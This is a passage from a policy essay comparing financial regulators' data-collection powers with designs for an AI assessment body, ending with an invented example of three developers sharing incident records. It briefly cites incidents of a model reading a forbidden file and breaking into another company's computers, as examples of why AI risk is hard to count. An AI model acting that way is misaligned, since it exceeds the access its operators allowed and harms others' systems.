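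Nguyen and colleagues are warier of industry money. They compare it to companies paying for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in 2008. The developers that support the plan would also help write the rules. Thomas himself warns that established companies would want to set the membership threshold to their own advantage.

Giving the power to a body other than the assessors avoids some of these problems. The EU's scientific panel already works this way, but the Commission can decline its requests. EU lawmakers could borrow the ESRB's "act or explain" duty and make the Commission either send the request or publish its reasons for refusing.

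Requiring those who refuse a request to explain why would not guarantee that the panel gets the evidence. The European Commission has gone years without acting on the ESRB's advice about money market funds. But readers of the panel's report would at least know what it had asked for and who had refused. The panel would also need fewer lawyers than a body with legal powers to demand data, and a hostile government would have fewer powers to take away from it.

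### Objections to compulsion

**A subpoena power might go unused.** The OFR has apparently made little or no use of its own, but it still got its repo data because firms obeyed its rule. A shortage of skilled staff is probably the greater danger. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said existing government institutions were poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the OFR's entire 2027 budget would pay for 62 engineers.

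A legal power to demand documents might make developers less candid, because employees who expect an official to read their drafts may stop writing down their doubts. METR learned from a private version of a report that Anthropic shared with it that the company was less sure of its estimate of AI's effect on research than the public version implied. If the law had required Anthropic to hand over every such document, its staff might have written the private version as guardedly as the public one.

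There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be, but the Bank of England's voluntary exercises show that firms will discuss how they expect to behave in a crisis when the Bank promises not to judge them individually. A sensible law would therefore require firms to disclose facts and leave opinions to voluntary discussion. A computer logs what a model did in the same way whether or not a regulator may read the log. A developer could decide to keep fewer logs, however, which is another reason for the law to specify what it must record.

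**Thieves might steal the data.** Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and his co-authors warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They add that FINRA's experience is no guide to this risk, because its examiners have never found anything that mattered to national security in its own right. A description of how a model broke into a hardened network might teach somebody else to do it. The risk is more than theoretical, because the OFR was reportedly broken into in 2024.

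Whether an AI assessment body needs similar legal powers depends largely on what it collects. It could study incident records without holding a copy of the model, and could read the most dangerous records at the developer's offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

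**The public might not trust secret evidence.** California does not release incident reports to the public, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the governor's and legislators' copies may be redacted. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also gives developers a confidential way to submit their summaries of risks from internal use.

Secrecy of this kind is a drawback, but voluntary access has it too, as the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show. A public body could do what METR did and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It could also let a second team of assessors repeat the work, as FSOC's member agencies can with the OFR's data. Nguyen and colleagues raise a separate concern, that people may not trust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. More access to developers' records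 would do little to earn that trust.

**An international body could not compel anyone on its own.** The ESRB can insist on data from national authorities because EU law binds them, but the UN's AI panel has no similar law to rely on. The United Nations University paper noted that a few private companies, mostly in the United States, held most of the safety expertise and computing power, which limited what the UN could do. Countries could pass laws that let their regulators collect evidence and share it with an international panel. But if the United States declined, the panel would depend on voluntary disclosure and on whatever American developers were required to tell regulators in other countries.

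### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Much of the danger in 2008 lay in the links between financial firms, so the evidence was scattered among them. One company usually holds the evidence about an AI model, so an AI assessment body would need legal powers more to check what a developer says about itself than to combine records from different companies. Comparing developers would still have some value, since the same failure at three companies might point to a fault in a training method they share.

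There are also far fewer AI developers than financial firms. The OFR had to design a threshold to capture about forty large borrowers and lenders, whereas an AI panel could write to each leading developer by name. This makes data collection cheaper, but it also makes confidentiality harder to protect. With only three companies, one refusal could remove a third of the evidence.

A short list of companies is easy to draw up only if the law is limited to the most advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* observes that under a broad definition, even Walmart would count as an AI company.

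Repo loans come in dollars, so the OFR can add them up. AI risk has no agreed unit. A model that reads a forbidden file and a model that breaks into another company's computers have caused one incident each, but a total of two tells the reader very little. Even technical measures can mislead. Radar Digital reports these scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
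|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. If an agency had ordered OpenAI to report only loss, it would have received accurate numbers but wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Until experts agree on better measures, it is safer to ask for the underlying records than for a score. Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose that a new body certify how developers test and monitor their models, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date.

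Evidence about AI changes faster than rules do. California's threshold had been in force for less than a year when Kaplan revealed how many Claude models fell below it. Thomas recommended the same threshold in July but called it imprecise, and he wanted the supervisor to be able to change it and to designate developers case by case. A repo loan, by contrast, works much as it did when the OFR ran its first pilot in 2015.

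The ESRB can ask other authorities for data only because supervisors have been collecting it from banks for decades. In AI, the European Commission's AI Office is just starting to collect data from companies, and state offices in the United States receive little more than incident reports and summaries. A duty like the OFR's to use other agencies' data first would achieve little in AI, because those agencies would have almost nothing to share.

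### Three developers, four designs

Suppose an international panel wants six months of safety incident records from three developers in three countries. The numbers are invented.

- Developer A has 30 records and will share them all.
- Developer B has 50, but 20 of them concern a model that it uses only internally, and it will not volunteer those.
- Developer C has 40 and would volunteer 25.

The countries where A and B are based have passed laws to help the panel. C's country has not.

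**Direct orders.** The panel writes to A and B and sets a deadline. Both have to answer, so it receives 80 records. It cannot compel C, but it can ask, and C's 25 records bring the total to 105. If B contests the order in court, its 50 records may arrive months late. Because the panel holds copies of all the records it receives, a single break-in could expose all three companies' failures. Governments that dislike the panel's findings can cut its budget.

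**Requests through national authorities.** The panel asks the regulators in A's and B's countries for their records, much as the ESRB would. The regulator in B's country has collected incident records only for released models, so it has 30 of B's 50. The panel receives 60 records, or 85 if it also asks C. This is probably the slowest design, because a regulator has to consider each request before releasing data. The ESRB's early requests sometimes needed the same authority's agreement three times. This design also leaves copies of the data in more offices, and either regulator might protect a developer that matters to its country's economy.

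**Voluntary access with a legal power in reserve.** The panel first asks all three developers for records and quickly receives 85. Its access terms let it publish a list of what each developer has refused, which includes B's refusal. The panel asks the regulator in B's country to order the release of the other 20. It ends up with 105 records, the same as with direct orders, but receives most of them without a dispute. It can read many of the records at the developers' offices and keep fewer copies. If a new government stops the regulator from helping, the panel still has the 85.

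**Contracts.** The panel signs an agreement with each developer and receives the same 85 records, but has no way to get the other 20. Negotiations might take weeks or months. The developers decide which data leave their buildings, which limits both theft and publication. Governments have little influence over the arrangement, but any developer can let its contract expire. Nguyen and colleagues would tie a developer's access commitments to several years of funding so that it could not quietly withdraw. That would make a contract more durable, but B would still share only what it had agreed to.

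| Design | Speed | Records, out of 120 | Secrecy | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | Fast unless a developer goes to court | 80, or 105 with C's help | The panel holds full copies | High: governments can cut the panel |
| Through national authorities | Slow | 60, or 85 with C's help | Several offices hold copies | High: each regulator can also delay or refuse |
| Voluntary, with a power in reserve | Fast for most records | 105 | The panel can read much of it on site | Moderate: cooperation can continue without the regulator |
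| Contracts | Fast once signed | 85 | Developers control what leaves | Low, but developers can walk away |

The ranking depends on how the developers behave. If C volunteered nothing, contracts would bring in only 60 records, compared with 80 under a reserve power. If B volunteered everything, contracts would do as well as any other design, including those with a legal power. The panel cannot know in advance which case applies, because a developer that hides records may also hide that they exist. That uncertainty is the main reason to have a power in reserve even while developers are cooperating.

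The reserve power works in this example only because the law in B's country covers a model that B never sells. It is doubtful whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model. The summaries that California requires would not contain B's 20 records.
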